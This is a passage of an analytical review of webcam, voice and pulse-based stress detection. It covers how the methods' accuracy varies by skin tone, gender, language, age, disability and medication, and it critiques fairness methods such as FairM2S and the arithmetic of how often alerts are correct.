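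Asking people about their stress less often over a longer period still yields few reports of high stress. A 56-day study in the same paper received an average of 0.84 responses per person per day, and fewer than 5% of them indicated high stress, which is at most two or three examples per person over the whole study.

Developers can get more examples of stress by lowering the threshold for what counts as stress, as Morshed and colleagues did with their separate cut-offs, but the software then learns to recognise milder stress. A person who changes jobs, moves their desk or buys a new laptop may have to start answering prompts again, because their old ratings may no longer fit.

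## Who is measured less well

Calibrating a stress detector to one person takes a steady supply of readings, and cameras provide fewer of them for people with darker skin. The best evidence comes from a Google system that measures heart rate, not stress. *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life* (Liao, Di Achille and colleagues, 2025) describes software that films the user's face for eight seconds after they unlock their phone and estimates heart rate from the clip. A stress detector that relied on pulse readings from a camera would also get fewer readings from people with darker skin.

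In the main test, 101 people used their own phones as usual for eight days while a chest strap recorded an ECG. They matched their skin to a visual scale from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), and the researchers sorted them into three groups by skin tone. The software gave each estimate a confidence score and discarded those with low scores.

| Skin tone | Average error | Usable readings | Usable readings from 200 unlocks |
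|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest (1–4) | 5.04% | 58% | 116 |
| Medium (5–7) | 5.12% | 45% | 90 |
| Darkest (8–10) | 7.84% | 25% | 50 |

The last column assumes that every unlock produces a clip. *Towards passive heart health monitoring via smartphone camera* (Teasley and Poh, 2026) reports the same three errors for the version published in *Nature*. It also confirms that the group with the darkest skin had the lowest share of usable readings, but the exact shares come from the 2025 preprint.

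### Equal accuracy, unequal service

Liao and colleagues call their measurements "equitable". They had decided in advance that no group's error should exceed everyone else's by 5 percentage points or more. The darkest-skinned group's error was 2.75 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.70), so the software passed their test. But the interval excludes zero, which means it was measurably less accurate for this group. The margin was also generous, since 5 points is about as large as the lightest-skinned group's entire error.

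These error figures cover only the readings that the software kept. Those readings are nearly as reliable for people with dark skin as for anyone else, but people with dark skin get them less than half as often as people with light skin.

Suppose a stress detector used these readings and, whenever it had a usable reading, caught 70% of stressful moments in every group. With one clip per moment, it would catch 41% of all stressful moments in the lightest group (0.58 × 0.70) and 18% in the darkest (0.25 × 0.70). This 23-point difference is an equal opportunity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of stressed people whom a system detects, and here it comes entirely from missing readings. The darkest group would also receive fewer false alerts, because it would have fewer usable readings.

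Repeated attempts narrow the gap. If each clip succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one usable reading over six unlocks would be 99% in the lightest group and 82% in the darkest. In practice, a dim room could spoil all six. Liao and colleagues suggest making more attempts when the signal is weak, but someone in the darkest group would need 464 clips a day to get 116 usable readings. The phone would have to film them more than twice as often as someone in the lightest group, which would use more battery and reduce their privacy.

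Missing readings also make it harder to establish what is normal for a person. Google's software needs at least 20 usable readings to estimate a day's resting heart rate. At the average rates in the table, that takes about 35 unlocks in the group with the lightest skin and 80 in the group with the darkest, so someone with dark skin who seldom unlocks their phone might rarely get an estimate. The estimates were also less accurate for the darkest group, with an average error of 5.86 beats a minute, compared with 3.72 for the lightest. The researchers' target was an error below 5 beats a minute, which the software met for the darkest group only from the third day, once it had combined several days of data.

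The accuracy of other software probably varies more between groups. Teasley and Poh compared Google's system with 15 published methods, and only Google's kept the average error below 10% in every group. Liao and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis in which the average error was about 3.4 beats a minute for Fitzpatrick skin types 1 to 5 but 13.6 for type 6, the darkest. Studies that combine types 5 and 6 can hide the larger error for type 6.

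Even Google's result is less certain in the laboratory, where researchers varied the lighting and asked people to exercise. The error was 3.81% in the group with the lightest skin and 8.93% in the group with the darkest. The paper describes 8.93% as significantly below the 10% limit, but the confidence interval, 5.60% to 12.60%, extends above it.

### Why darker skin returns a weaker pulse

Melanin in the skin lies above the blood vessels that carry the pulse, so light passes through it both on the way in and on the way back to the camera. If darker skin lets through half as much light each way, only a quarter as much returns with the pulse in it. Glare stays the same because it bounces off the surface without entering the skin, so the pulse makes up a smaller share of what the camera records. Dividing each colour by its average, as POS does, cannot fully correct for this because the average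 includes the glare.

Melanin also strongly absorbs green light, the colour in which the pulse is clearest. Incandescent bulbs give off little green light, and in Google's laboratory, the group with the darkest skin had its largest errors under those bulbs.

The size of the effect of skin tone is less certain. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Diverse Populations* (2026) cites simulations of wristbands in which signal quality fell by up to 15% between the lightest and darkest skin, and by more in people with severe obesity. But *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* (2026), a review of optical pulse sensing, describes conflicting results from real devices. Several studies found larger heart-rate errors in darker skin, while a test of six commercial wearables found no significant effect.

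Wristbands are only an indirect guide to how cameras perform, because they hold their own light source against the skin, while a camera depends on room light. Evidence from both suggests that a weaker signal need not cause errors if enough of it remains.

A 15% loss of signal also seems too small to explain why usable readings fell by more than half. Cameras may lose more signal than wristbands do, but Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may also have differed in activity, lighting and which of 26 phone models they used.

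Heart rate variability measurements could lose more accuracy than heart rate measurements, because they depend on the exact timing of each beat. In the earlier example, timing errors of about 10 ms raised the measured RMSSD from a true value of 24 ms to about 34 ms. If a weaker signal doubled those errors, the measured value would be about 55 ms, and software could misinterpret the noise as a sign that the person is calm.

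### People missing from the data

Better lighting or a longer recording can help with a weak signal, but neither helps much if developers trained the software on few people like the user. If the test data also lacks such people, nobody will notice the problem. Google deliberately recruited about a third of its participants from the group with the darkest skin tones, but most researchers work with much narrower samples.

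Mishra had 218 recordings from five public datasets but could not analyse skin tone because only two people had skin-tone labels. The average error was 5.51 beats a minute for the person with type 3 skin and 10.15 for the person with type 4. The two also differed in other ways, including filming conditions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of skin tone.

Mishra then tried to calculate everyone's skin tone from the videos, using a standard colour measure called the individual typology angle, in which lower angles mean darker skin. The results ranged from −90° to 94° and mostly reflected the camera's exposure and colour settings. In one dataset of light-skinned people filmed in dim light, the median was −46°, which would indicate very dark skin. Mishra concludes that researchers have to measure skin tone with an instrument when they make the recording, because they cannot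 recover it later. Researchers may therefore never be able to use many existing datasets to find out how well software works on darker skin.

Researchers sometimes exclude people because they know the method works poorly for them. In one experiment in *Validity and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task*, the camera was the only source of heart-rate data, so the researchers included only white participants. They acknowledge that this undercuts the purpose of an online test meant for large samples. The choice protected their data quality, but if many teams do the same, developers will have little data to improve the method.

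Other gaps reflect where researchers recruit. *Clinical validation of video-based vital sign monitoring in the intensive care unit*, for example, drew mostly lighter-skinned patients from Eindhoven, the Netherlands. *Clinical validation of non-contact vital signs in an emergency department setting* had a more diverse sample of 111 people in Houston, of whom 70 were Black and 25 had the darkest skin type, but it excluded anyone with facial scarring.

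Older people are also scarce. In Google's free-living test, about 4% of participants were over 59.

Shelke and colleagues report that many public mental-health datasets lack complete gender labels, and that about 27.5% of participants withhold demographic information because of privacy concerns or past discrimination. People who have experienced discrimination may be especially likely to withhold it, so the groups most at risk of unequal treatment could be the hardest to check.

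### Gender and race in the voice

*Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health* (Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari, 2024) examined anxiety during public speaking, which is close to stress but not the same. The study used 229 recordings of 30 native English speakers from VerBio, the collection of speeches mentioned earlier. Its software estimated each person's self-reported anxiety from four features: pitch, loudness, and small irregularities in the timing (jitter) and strength (shimmer) of the vocal folds' vibrations. Each test used a speaker who had been left out of the training data.

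| Group | Speakers | Self-reported anxiety | Estimated anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American women | 3 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| Hispanic women | 2 | 54.7 | 51.8 |
| White women | 9 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| African American men | 3 | 44.3 | 51.3 |
| Hispanic men | 7 | 56.8 | 51.8 |
| White men | 6 | 51.8 | 51.9 |

Speakers' own anxiety ratings differed by up to 15 points between racial and ethnic groups, but the software's estimates differed by less than two. The average rating across all the recordings was about 50, and the software gave every group a score close to that. Its estimates were therefore fairly accurate for white speakers, whose own ratings were near the average, but it overestimated the anxiety of African American speakers by 7 to 8 points and underestimated that of Hispanic speakers by 3 to 5.

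A fairness score can hide the fact that some groups are measured less well. Yang and colleagues calculated one from the difference in relative error between groups, where 1 means no difference. African American speakers scored 0.975 compared with white speakers. The errors used to calculate the score also look too low. The paper gives an error of 9% for African American women, but estimating 50 for a group that averages 42 is an error of about 20%. Some groups had only two or three speakers, so one unusual person could have changed the result.

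Their second experiment shows that software can treat groups equally and still work poorly for all of them. It tested depression detection in interviews with 44 women and 63 men, of whom 17 women and 14 men met the study's threshold for depression. Using the original voice features, the software flagged only one woman and one man.

Newer tests show large gender gaps, but these need to be interpreted carefully. In *Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained three large speech models on clinical interviews and tested them on ten-second segments. Before any correction for gender, one model's F1 score for detecting depression was 62% on women and 22% on men.

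That gap does not mean that depression is easier to hear in women, because 74% of the women's test segments came from depressed speakers, compared with 19% of the men's. Always answering "depressed" would have scored 85% on women and 32% on men, better than the model did on either group. Only 30% of the women's training segments came from depressed speakers, which may have made the model too reluctant to flag women.

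The same study's results for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) are more worrying for women. All three models had lower F1 scores on women than on men, and the worst scored 11% on women, against 50% on men. PTSD was more common in the women's test segments, which should have made a high F1 score easier to reach. However, only 429 of the 2,067 test segments came from women, and detecting depression or PTSD is not a direct test of detecting stress.

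Most of the evidence on stress that is broken down by gender concerns voice pitch. *The Fundamental Frequency of Voice as a Potential Stress Biomarker* (Veiga, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) combined ten studies with 583 participants. Under stress, pitch rose by 0.71 standard deviations in groups of women and 0.68 in groups of men. Only the women's result was statistically significant, mainly because the men's came from just 39 people in two groups.

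Pitch rose by only 0.14 in groups that included both men and women, much less than in groups of women. This difference may be due to the task rather than gender. All four mixed groups read from a script or gave other standardised speech, while most of the groups of women spoke freely, and pitch rose much more in free speech overall. After Veiga and colleagues adjusted for studies that probably went unpublished, the overall rise in pitch shrank to 0.17 and was no longer significant.

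Findings conflict on whether emotion recognition is less accurate for men or women. *CO-VADA* (2025) cites higher accuracy for women, while Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study with better results for men. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, notes that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's. A model that works equally well on studio recordings of men and women could therefore still do worse on women over the phone.

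### Accent, language and age

Some stress detectors use a transcript of what people say as well as how they say it, so transcription errors can cause errors in the stress score. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* reports that, in a test on home healthcare recordings, one commercial transcription system got a median of 50% of words wrong for Black patients and 33% for white patients. Newer transcription systems may make fewer mistakes.

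A speaker's language can affect a stress detector even if it ignores words. In Mandarin, pitch helps distinguish words, so some changes in pitch have nothing to do with emotion. *Cross-Linguistic Acoustic Biomarkers of Cognitive Impairment Across Interactive and Single-Speaker Speech Tasks* (2026) compared speech in Spanish, Mandarin, English and Japanese. Timing features worked consistently across all the datasets, but the most useful pitch features differed between tonal and non-tonal languages. Because the study was about cognitive impairment, it only suggests that pauses and speaking rate might be more reliable inputs than pitch for a stress detector used in several languages.

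Geng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages*, found that people initially recognised emotion across Chinese, German and English better than software did. After further training on the new language, the software performed about as well as native speakers. Developers with suitable recordings may therefore be able to fix a large gap between languages.

*How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (Borre, Wold and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference by age or language in how well software recognised emotions in speech. Twelve Danish teenagers and 12 adults aged 55 to 82 said "It is time to get ready" in happy, sad, angry and calm voices, in both English and Danish. The result is mildly reassuring, but with 12 people in each age group the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and acted emotions may be unusually clear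 in any language.

Results from a larger dataset are somewhat more encouraging. *Predicting PANSS symptoms in schizophrenia spectrum disorders using speech only* tested software on patients from several countries and found that age, sex and education had no major effect on its errors overall. However, the software was less accurate for men on one symptom, social withdrawal. The study suggests that unequal accuracy is avoidable, but a result for schizophrenia cannot establish that a stress detector is fair.

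*Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) reviewed 68 studies, of which two were on stress. Only two of the 68 tested their findings on an independent dataset. Almost half of the studies came from China, the United States and Germany, while India and Chile had one each.

Older people are also underrepresented. The participants in Veiga and colleagues' analysis were all aged 18 to 46, and Borre and colleagues cite a review in which only five of 92 speech-emotion datasets included people over 65. Older voices can be hoarser and less steady, which a detector trained on students might classify as strain.

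### Faces and disability

There is even less evidence on group differences in stress detection from the face. No adequate published test appears to compare its accuracy between men and women, between age groups or across cultures, or to cover autistic people or people with facial paralysis. The following points are therefore inferences from how the software works.

Facial paralysis removes some of the movements that the software measures. The face-based model that Kassiotis and colleagues trained missed stress mainly in people whose faces hardly moved, so it would probably miss it in many people with paralysis too. If only one side of the face is affected, the software might mistake the asymmetry for an expression. A personal baseline could prevent that mistake, because the asymmetry is constant, but it could not make up for the missing movements.

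Autistic people vary widely, and some express distress in ways that a model trained on other people would not recognise. Someone who habitually looks away from a screen could trigger false alarms in a system that uses gaze. Someone else might use a practised smile to hide discomfort, as many people do at work. Cultural differences in how openly people show distress could cause similar errors. A face veil causes a more basic problem because it covers most of the skin and muscles that the camera has to record.

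More is known about speech disabilities, though mainly from tools that transcribe speech. Lin and colleagues report that voice assistants often fail badly for people who stutter, and that many systems assume a typical pause length and cut speakers off when they pause for longer. A stress detector that counts pauses could similarly mistake a stutter for hesitation under pressure. *Using voice and speech data in healthcare*, a review of ethical and legal issues, notes that databases appear to contain too many "typical adult speakers", meaning adults without speech disorders who do not belong to minority communities. A model trained on such a database has few examples from which to learn to distinguish a speech disability from stress.

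### Medicines that change the pulse

A pulse-based stress app can give a wrong reading for someone whose medicine changes their heart rate, even if the camera measures their pulse accurately. In the propranolol experiment described earlier, men who took the drug felt stressed while their heart rate stayed flat. Doctors also prescribe propranolol for the physical symptoms of anxiety, so pulse-based apps may work worst for some of the people most interested in a stress app.

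Starting or stopping a medicine can also make a personal baseline wrong. Suppose someone's resting heart rate averages 76 beats a minute when they set up an app, then falls to 64 on a beta-blocker. If an argument raises it to 72, the app may report that they are calmer than usual. According to the blood-pressure review mentioned above, optical devices can report misleading trends after a change in treatment for much the same reason.

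Some asthma inhalers and stimulants prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) can cause the opposite error by raising the heart rate, which software might classify as stress. Atrial fibrillation makes the gaps between beats irregular, so it can raise RMSSD and make a person look relaxed. An app could ask about medicines and heart conditions and reset the baseline after a change, but users would have to disclose more health information. None of the tests of camera-based stress detection covered here report accuracy separately for people who take these medicines.

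### When the same label means different things

Even with a strong signal and a diverse sample, the stress label may not mean the same thing for everyone. In Yang and colleagues' study, Hispanic speakers reported more anxiety than white speakers, and African American speakers reported less. These could be real differences in how anxious people felt, or they could reflect how willing people were to admit anxiety or how they used the rating scale. The software's predictions erased these differences, which was an error if they were real. But if they came from how people reported anxiety, software that reproduced them perfectly would have been biased.

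The choice of questionnaire can change how accurate a model appears. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* tested a voice model for depression on pregnant participants. With the same people and recordings, its AUC was 0.645 against one depression questionnaire and 0.510, barely better than guessing, against another. The first questionnaire focuses more on feelings, while the second also covers bodily symptoms, which pregnancy can cause without depression. Stress questionnaires that ask about poor sleep or tiredness could have the same problem with new parents, shift workers and people with chronic illness.

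Labels supplied by observers can reflect the observers' assumptions. Lin and colleagues list the subjectivity of emotion labels as a source of bias in speech software. If raters tend to hear an accent as tense, a model trained on their ratings will learn to label it as tense too. The model would still score well for speakers with that accent, because the test labels contain the same mistake.

Setting a separate cut-off for each person, as Morshed and colleagues did, removes real differences in stress between people as well as differences in how they use the rating scale. If one group of workers has far worse conditions than another, the two groups will look equally stressed.

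## Attempts to make errors equal between groups

Researchers have tried to make errors more equal by changing how they train a detector, where they set its cut-off or what it measures. To judge whether a remedy works, they first have to decide what should be equal. If *D* is a group's detection rate and *F* is its false-alarm rate, three common measures are:

Equal opportunity gap = |D(men) − D(women)|

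Equalized odds gap = ½ × (|D(men) − D(women)| + |F(men) − F(women)|)

Disparate impact = the lower share of people flagged ÷ the higher share

The target is 0 for both gaps and 1 for disparate impact. The table applies them to an invented detector.

| | 100 men | 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed people flagged | 28 of 40 (70%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Unstressed people flagged | 12 of 60 (20%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
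| Everyone flagged | 40 | 50 |

The equal opportunity gap is 0.10, the equalized odds gap is 0.15 and the disparate impact is 0.8. A perfect detector would flag the 40 stressed men and the 50 stressed women, so its disparate impact would also be 0.8. If one group is more stressed, a detector can reach a disparate impact of 1 only by making mistakes.

Software that flagged all 200 people would have a detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 100% in both groups. It would get a perfect score on all three measures, despite being wrong about all 110 unstressed people.

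### How FairM2S works

Shelke and colleagues, whose face and voice measurements appeared earlier, designed FairM2S, a system with four main parts, to detect stress equally well in men and women.

The software trains a neural network so that it can be adapted to new people from a few examples. In each round, it adjusts the network to a handful of people labelled as stressed or unstressed, tests it on others, and then changes the network's starting point so that the next adjustment should work better. After training, a developer can adapt the network with one, three or five examples each of stressed and unstressed people.

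Each training step adjusts the software to reduce a total of the classification error, the equalized odds gap and two smaller terms that discourage weak or overconfident distinctions. The gap is calculated from average scores instead of yes-or-no answers. If stressed men score 0.8 on average and stressed women 0.6, the difference of 0.2 increases the total, so training pushes the scores together. This cannot work with only one stressed and one unstressed example, because the one stressed person is either a man or a woman and there is no one of the other sex to compare them with.

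**Masked gradients.** A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the network, used to adjust the weights to reduce the network's error. A second, smaller network multiplies each number by a value between −1 and 1. This is meant to weaken changes that would favour one gender.

**Removing the direction of disagreement.** The software also calculates separate gradients for men and women. Their difference, *d*, is the direction in which a change would help one group more than the other. The software removes that part from the masked gradient, *g*:

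g(fair) = g − (g · d / |d|²) × d

Suppose the network has two weights, the men's gradient is (3, 1), the women's is (1, 1) and the masked gradient is (2, 1). Then *d* is (2, 0), and the formula leaves (0, 1). A small step using this remaining gradient reduces the error by the same amount for both groups. This keeps the difference in error from growing, but it also blocks steps that would narrow the difference by helping the worse-off group more, so any narrowing has to come from the penalty.

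### The recordings and their labels

Shelke and colleagues also released SAVSD, a dataset of the speeches by 128 students described earlier. They recorded the 94 men and 34 women with a cheap Redmi 9A smartphone on a tripod. Each student received a random topic and had 20 seconds to prepare.

The labels came from seven questions based on the Depression Anxiety Stress Scales (DASS), which ask about the past week. The University of New South Wales, which hosts the DASS, advises in its *DASS FAQ (Frequently Asked Questions)* that it is "not really suitable" for measuring how someone feels right now, partly because some questions concern other situations. Researchers can change the period but should report doing so. SAVSD also divides people into "high" and "low", whereas the university recommends using the scores themselves in most research. Equal detection rates on these labels may therefore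 not mean equal detection of stress during the speech.

The team also tested FairM2S on two existing datasets. One was StressID, which contains webcam, voice and body recordings of 65 people, 18 of them women (Chaptoukaev, Strizhkova and colleagues, *StressID*, 2023). Participants rated their own stress after each task, and a rating of 5 or more out of 10 counted as stressed. Shelke and colleagues used recordings in which 53 people, 13 of them women, described their strengths and weaknesses as if in a job interview.

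The other dataset, AVD, contains speeches by 101 people, 35 of them women. Its labels combine two five-point ratings, one of nervousness and one of how speakers felt about themselves. An average of 3 counted as stressed, so someone who chose the midpoint on both questions got that label.

### Testing the claims

The paper's summary gives an accuracy of 78.1% and an equal opportunity gap of 0.06. Both figures come from the StressID dataset, where always answering "stressed" would be right about 70% of the time.

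| Dataset | Always "stressed" | Accuracy with 1, 3 and 5 examples | Equal opportunity gap with 1, 3 and 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVSD | 52% | 61.5%, 60.3%, 60.3% | 0.060, 0.429, 0.012 |
| StressID | 70% | 78.1%, 78.1%, 75.0% | 0.062, 0.104, 0.062 |
| AVD | 54% | 64.3%, 64.3%, 67.9% | 0.000, 0.150, 0.100 |

FairM2S beat five other methods on StressID, but all of those methods scored below 70%. On SAVSD, the paper highlights an 80% fall in the gap, from 0.060 with one example to 0.012 with five, but does not explain why the gap reached 0.429 with three. Such a large jump would be surprising if extra examples were making the system fairer, so chance is a more likely explanation.

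The paper does not state how many people were in each test, so the participant and run counts below are inferred from its published averages and spreads. FairM2S's scores are consistent with 39 test participants from SAVSD, 16 from StressID and 28 from AVD, and with two runs per setting, although the paper describes five.

On StressID, the reported accuracy would then come from getting 12 people right in one run and 13 in the other. Always answering "stressed" would have got 11 right. The software would have flagged all four women in the test group as stressed in both runs. Three of them were stressed and one was not, so women would have a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%, compared with a false-alarm rate of 50% for men. The equalized odds gap would be 0.25 in one run and 0.31 in the other, far above the reported 0.06.

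One unstressed woman is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but the example shows why omitting that rate matters. FairM2S trains on both parts of the equalized odds gap, the differences between groups in detection rate and in false-alarm rate, but the paper reports only the difference in detection rate. Shelke and colleagues note that false alarms and missed stress are both harmful.

The SAVSD test group would have included only six stressed women, so detecting one more or one fewer would change their detection rate by 17 percentage points. With five examples, the software would have classified 27 of the 39 people correctly in one run and 20 in the other, no better than always answering "stressed". The AVD result with one example, a gap of exactly zero, would include a run in which the software flagged everyone.

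Measuring the gap in detection rates between men and women precisely requires larger test groups. If detection rates were near 70%, measuring the gap to within 10 percentage points would take about 160 stressed men and 160 stressed women. SAVSD has 21 stressed women in total. Recruiting a better balance is possible, since the face-video dataset in *MUPA²S* has 34 women among 58 people, but that is still far too few for a precise comparison.

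The disparate impact scores are also hard to interpret. In SAVSD, 62% of women and 48% of men are labelled "stressed", so a perfect detector would have a disparate impact of about 0.78. The paper treats a rise from 0.837 to 0.914 as an improvement, although it moves the system further from 0.78.

The work is still useful because SAVSD includes gender labels, which other researchers can use to check for unequal errors. Shelke and colleagues kept test participants out of the training data and published a fairness measure beside every accuracy figure, so readers can check the claim. FairM2S may also detect some stress. On StressID's spoken tasks, Chaptoukaev and colleagues' own models averaged 62% across the stressed and unstressed classes using video or voice alone, and at most 65% with body sensors added. FairM2S scores about 68% in the reconstruction, but its tests covered only one of those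 tasks and would have included just five unstressed people.

### Hiding gender from the model

Kim and colleagues tried adversarial training on the depression and PTSD detectors described in the previous section. They added a component that predicts the speaker's gender, then trained the rest of the network to make that prediction harder. If a detector cannot distinguish men from women, its output should depend less on gender.

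The results varied by condition. For PTSD, the weakest model's F1 score rose from 11% to 42% for women and from 50% to 51% for men, which cut the difference from 39 points to 9. For depression, the difference barely changed in two models (from 40 points to 38 and from 16 to 15) and grew from 9 to 12 in the third. Equal F1 scores would not guarantee equal error rates, because the conditions were not equally common in men and women.

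The paper's largest overall gain, 13 points for depression, calls for particular caution. After adversarial training, the depression model's reported F1 was 58% overall, but 34% for men and 49% for women. An overall F1 must lie between the two groups' scores, so these figures cannot all describe the same predictions.

*EMO-Debias* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 remedies for gender bias in recognising emotion from speech. This is indirect evidence about stress, but the datasets were much larger. The researchers skewed the training data so that each emotion had 20 recordings from one gender for every one from the other. For example, most of the angry recordings came from men and most of the sad ones from women. The table shows the resulting gender gaps in detection rate, combined across emotions, for one speech model.

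| Training method | Podcast speech | Acted speech |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed data, no remedy | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Adversarial training | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Penalty for unequal errors | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| More weight for the rarer gender | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Balanced data, no remedy | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Adversarial training made the software assign emotions to men and women at more similar rates, but it also made the detection gaps much larger. A developer who checked only those rates would have concluded that the training had worked. Lin and colleagues suggest that removing gender information also disrupted the relationships between emotions that occur together. A penalty similar to the one in FairM2S made little difference.

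Reweighting worked better. It left overall accuracy unchanged on acted speech but lowered the average F1 score from 0.43 to 0.37 on podcasts. Balanced data gave equal or smaller gaps and kept F1 at 0.41, so collecting more recordings from the missing group may be better than correcting for its absence.

*Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026) points out that even when groups are equally represented in the training data, a model can rely on differences in the rooms or lighting in which they were recorded. Several remedies tested in the paper had limited effects. Some increased bias, and others made errors more equal but reduced accuracy.

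### Separate cut-offs

A simpler option is to leave the model unchanged and set different cut-offs for men and women. Shelke and colleagues cite a study of 132 people in which adjusting thresholds after training improved fairness and reduced the F1 score only slightly.

In the invented example at the start of this section, a lower cut-off for women could raise their detection rate from 60% to 70% and close the equal opportunity gap. It would also flag more unstressed women, whose false-alarm rate is already twice the men's. Changing a cut-off only trades missed stress against false alarms. If a model separates stressed from unstressed people less well in one group, cut-offs can make both error rates equal only by worsening the results for the other group.

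Separate cut-offs also require each user's gender and enough data to set a cut-off for each group. With six stressed women in the data, the best cut-off for women could depend on one person's score.

### Adapting to each person

Personal calibration avoids sorting people into groups. *MuSACo* (2025) tested it on ten people from the StressID dataset, using face video and a skin-conductance sensor on the palm. The method selects the people in the training data who most resemble the new user, then adapts the model to the user's unlabelled recordings by treating the model's most confident predictions as correct.

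| Adaptation | Average accuracy | Lowest to highest person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 30% to 80% |
| Unlabelled recordings of the user | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| Labelled recordings of the user | 91% | 83% to 98% |

Adaptation helped the people with the least accurate results most, so it could narrow gaps between groups without anyone disclosing their gender or race. But the paper does not report results by gender, and ten people would be too few for a useful comparison. The 91% figure may also be too high, because each person's training and test data came from the same laboratory session. In daily life, collecting labelled recordings would require the weeks of prompts described earlier.

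### Adding radio sensing

None of these methods can restore a pulse signal that the camera failed to record, but a different sensor might help people with darker skin. *CardiacMamba* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) combined face video with a 77 GHz radar that measures the tiny chest movements made by each heartbeat. Radar does not depend on room light or on how much light the skin absorbs.

The test covered the system's heart-rate estimates, not stress detection, and used recordings from a dataset of 91 people, 14 of whom had dark skin. The average error differed by 0.26 beats a minute between people with light and dark skin. The difference was 0.67 for an earlier system that combined video and radar, and 2.22 for a neural network that used only video.

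It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the radar, because Wu and colleagues do not report errors by skin tone for their video-only version. That version had an overall error of 1.20 beats a minute, compared with 0.96 for the combined system. A better video network alone might have closed much of the gap between the skin-tone groups. One radar-only method in their comparison was inaccurate for everyone, but its error still differed by 1.32 between the two groups. Skin colour should not affect radar, so some of these differences probably reflect chance or other characteristics of the 14 people with dark skin.

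An ordinary laptop has no such radar, so users would have to buy an extra device.

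## What alerts do: error arithmetic and trials

Most stress monitors send alerts, such as a message suggesting a break. The useful number for the person who receives one is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on how often the software is wrong and how rare stress is, so it can be low even when the software seems accurate.

### How often an alert is right

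As an illustration, suppose a detector catches 80% of stressed moments and wrongly flags 20% of the others, and its user is stressed in 10% of checks. The first two figures are optimistic for webcam software, since Morshed and colleagues' system did poorly on new workers. Many published accuracy figures also rest on very few people. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* (Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of stress detection in students, half of which used WESAD, the laboratory dataset of 15 people.

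The user is stressed in 10 of 100 checks, and the software flags 8 of those 10. It also flags 18 of the 90 calm checks. Of the 26 alerts in total, 8 (31%) are correct.

If *p* is the share of checks in which the person is stressed, and *D* and *F* are again the detection and false-alarm rates, the general formula is:

Positive predictive value = (D × p) ÷ (D × p + F × (1 − p))

In a laboratory test where half the recordings are made under stress, *p* is 50%, and 80% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. The share falls to 31% only because stress is rarer.

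A phone that checks 40 times a day would give this user about 7 false alerts and 3 correct ones. For a rarer event, such as a mental-health crisis present in 0.1% of checks, only about one alert in 250 would be correct. This assumes the software catches 80% of crises, which there is no good reason to expect of software trained on data from people doing mental arithmetic and mock job interviews.

### Why more checks may not help

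If errors were independent from one check to the next, a calm person would have about a 1 in 7,500 chance of getting through 40 checks without a false alert. Everyone would get roughly the same number of false alerts, about eight on a completely calm day.

In practice, errors cluster because their causes last. A cold can change someone's voice for a week, and a heavy brow is permanent. Over 40 checks, a false-alarm rate of 20% could mean eight false alerts for every calm user, or 40 for one user in five and none for the rest. Published averages rarely show which is happening, although the second case would make the product unusable for a fifth of its users.

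Clustering also limits the benefit of sending an alert only after two positive checks in a row. If errors were independent, this rule would cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 4% and the detection rate from 80% to 64%, and the share of alerts that are correct would rise from 31% to 64%. If the second check always repeated the first one's errors, that share would stay at 31%. Checks a few minutes apart, in the same chair and light, are probably closer to the second case. Waiting longer between checks makes their errors less alike, but the stressful moment may pass in the meantime.

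### Stricter thresholds and missing readings

Developers can also raise the score needed for an alert. The table shows how this would affect the illustrative detector, assuming that scores for stressed and calm moments form two bell curves of equal width and that the user is stressed in four of 40 daily checks.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alerts a day | Stressed checks missed a day | Alerts that are right | Right if the target is a crisis (0.1% of checks) |
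|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 7.2 | 0.8 | 31% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 52% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 53% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 26% | 0.4 | 3.0 | 74% | 2.5% |

The strictest setting is tolerable for someone who wants an occasional reminder to take a break, because missing three out of four stressed checks does little harm. It is unsuitable for detecting crises, because it misses most of them and 39 out of 40 of its alerts are false.

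Abstention, where the software refuses to score poor recordings, can make alerts less trustworthy. Suppose people move and talk more under stress, so the software scores 65% of calm checks but only 30% of stressed ones. If error rates on the scored checks stayed the same, the share of alerts that are correct would fall from 31% to 17%. To get back to 31%, the false-alarm rate on those checks would have to drop from 20% to about 9%.

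Another approach is to decide in advance how many alerts to send. In *Triggering just-in-time adaptive interventions*, Bögemann, Krause and colleagues (2026) combined wristband readings with short questionnaires and set each student's threshold so that 40% of their check-ins in a baseline week would have counted as stressful. Students who were never very stressed would still receive prompts, which the researchers intended because they wanted the exercises to become a habit. Among the 176 people they analysed, 43% of check-ins triggered a prompt.

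An alert of this kind means "more stressed than usual for you", and "usual" was measured during a week that the students had been told to keep free of exams and deadlines. Such alerts may be a sensible way to schedule exercises, but they would be a poor basis for telling anyone that something is wrong.

### Separating the detector from the exercise

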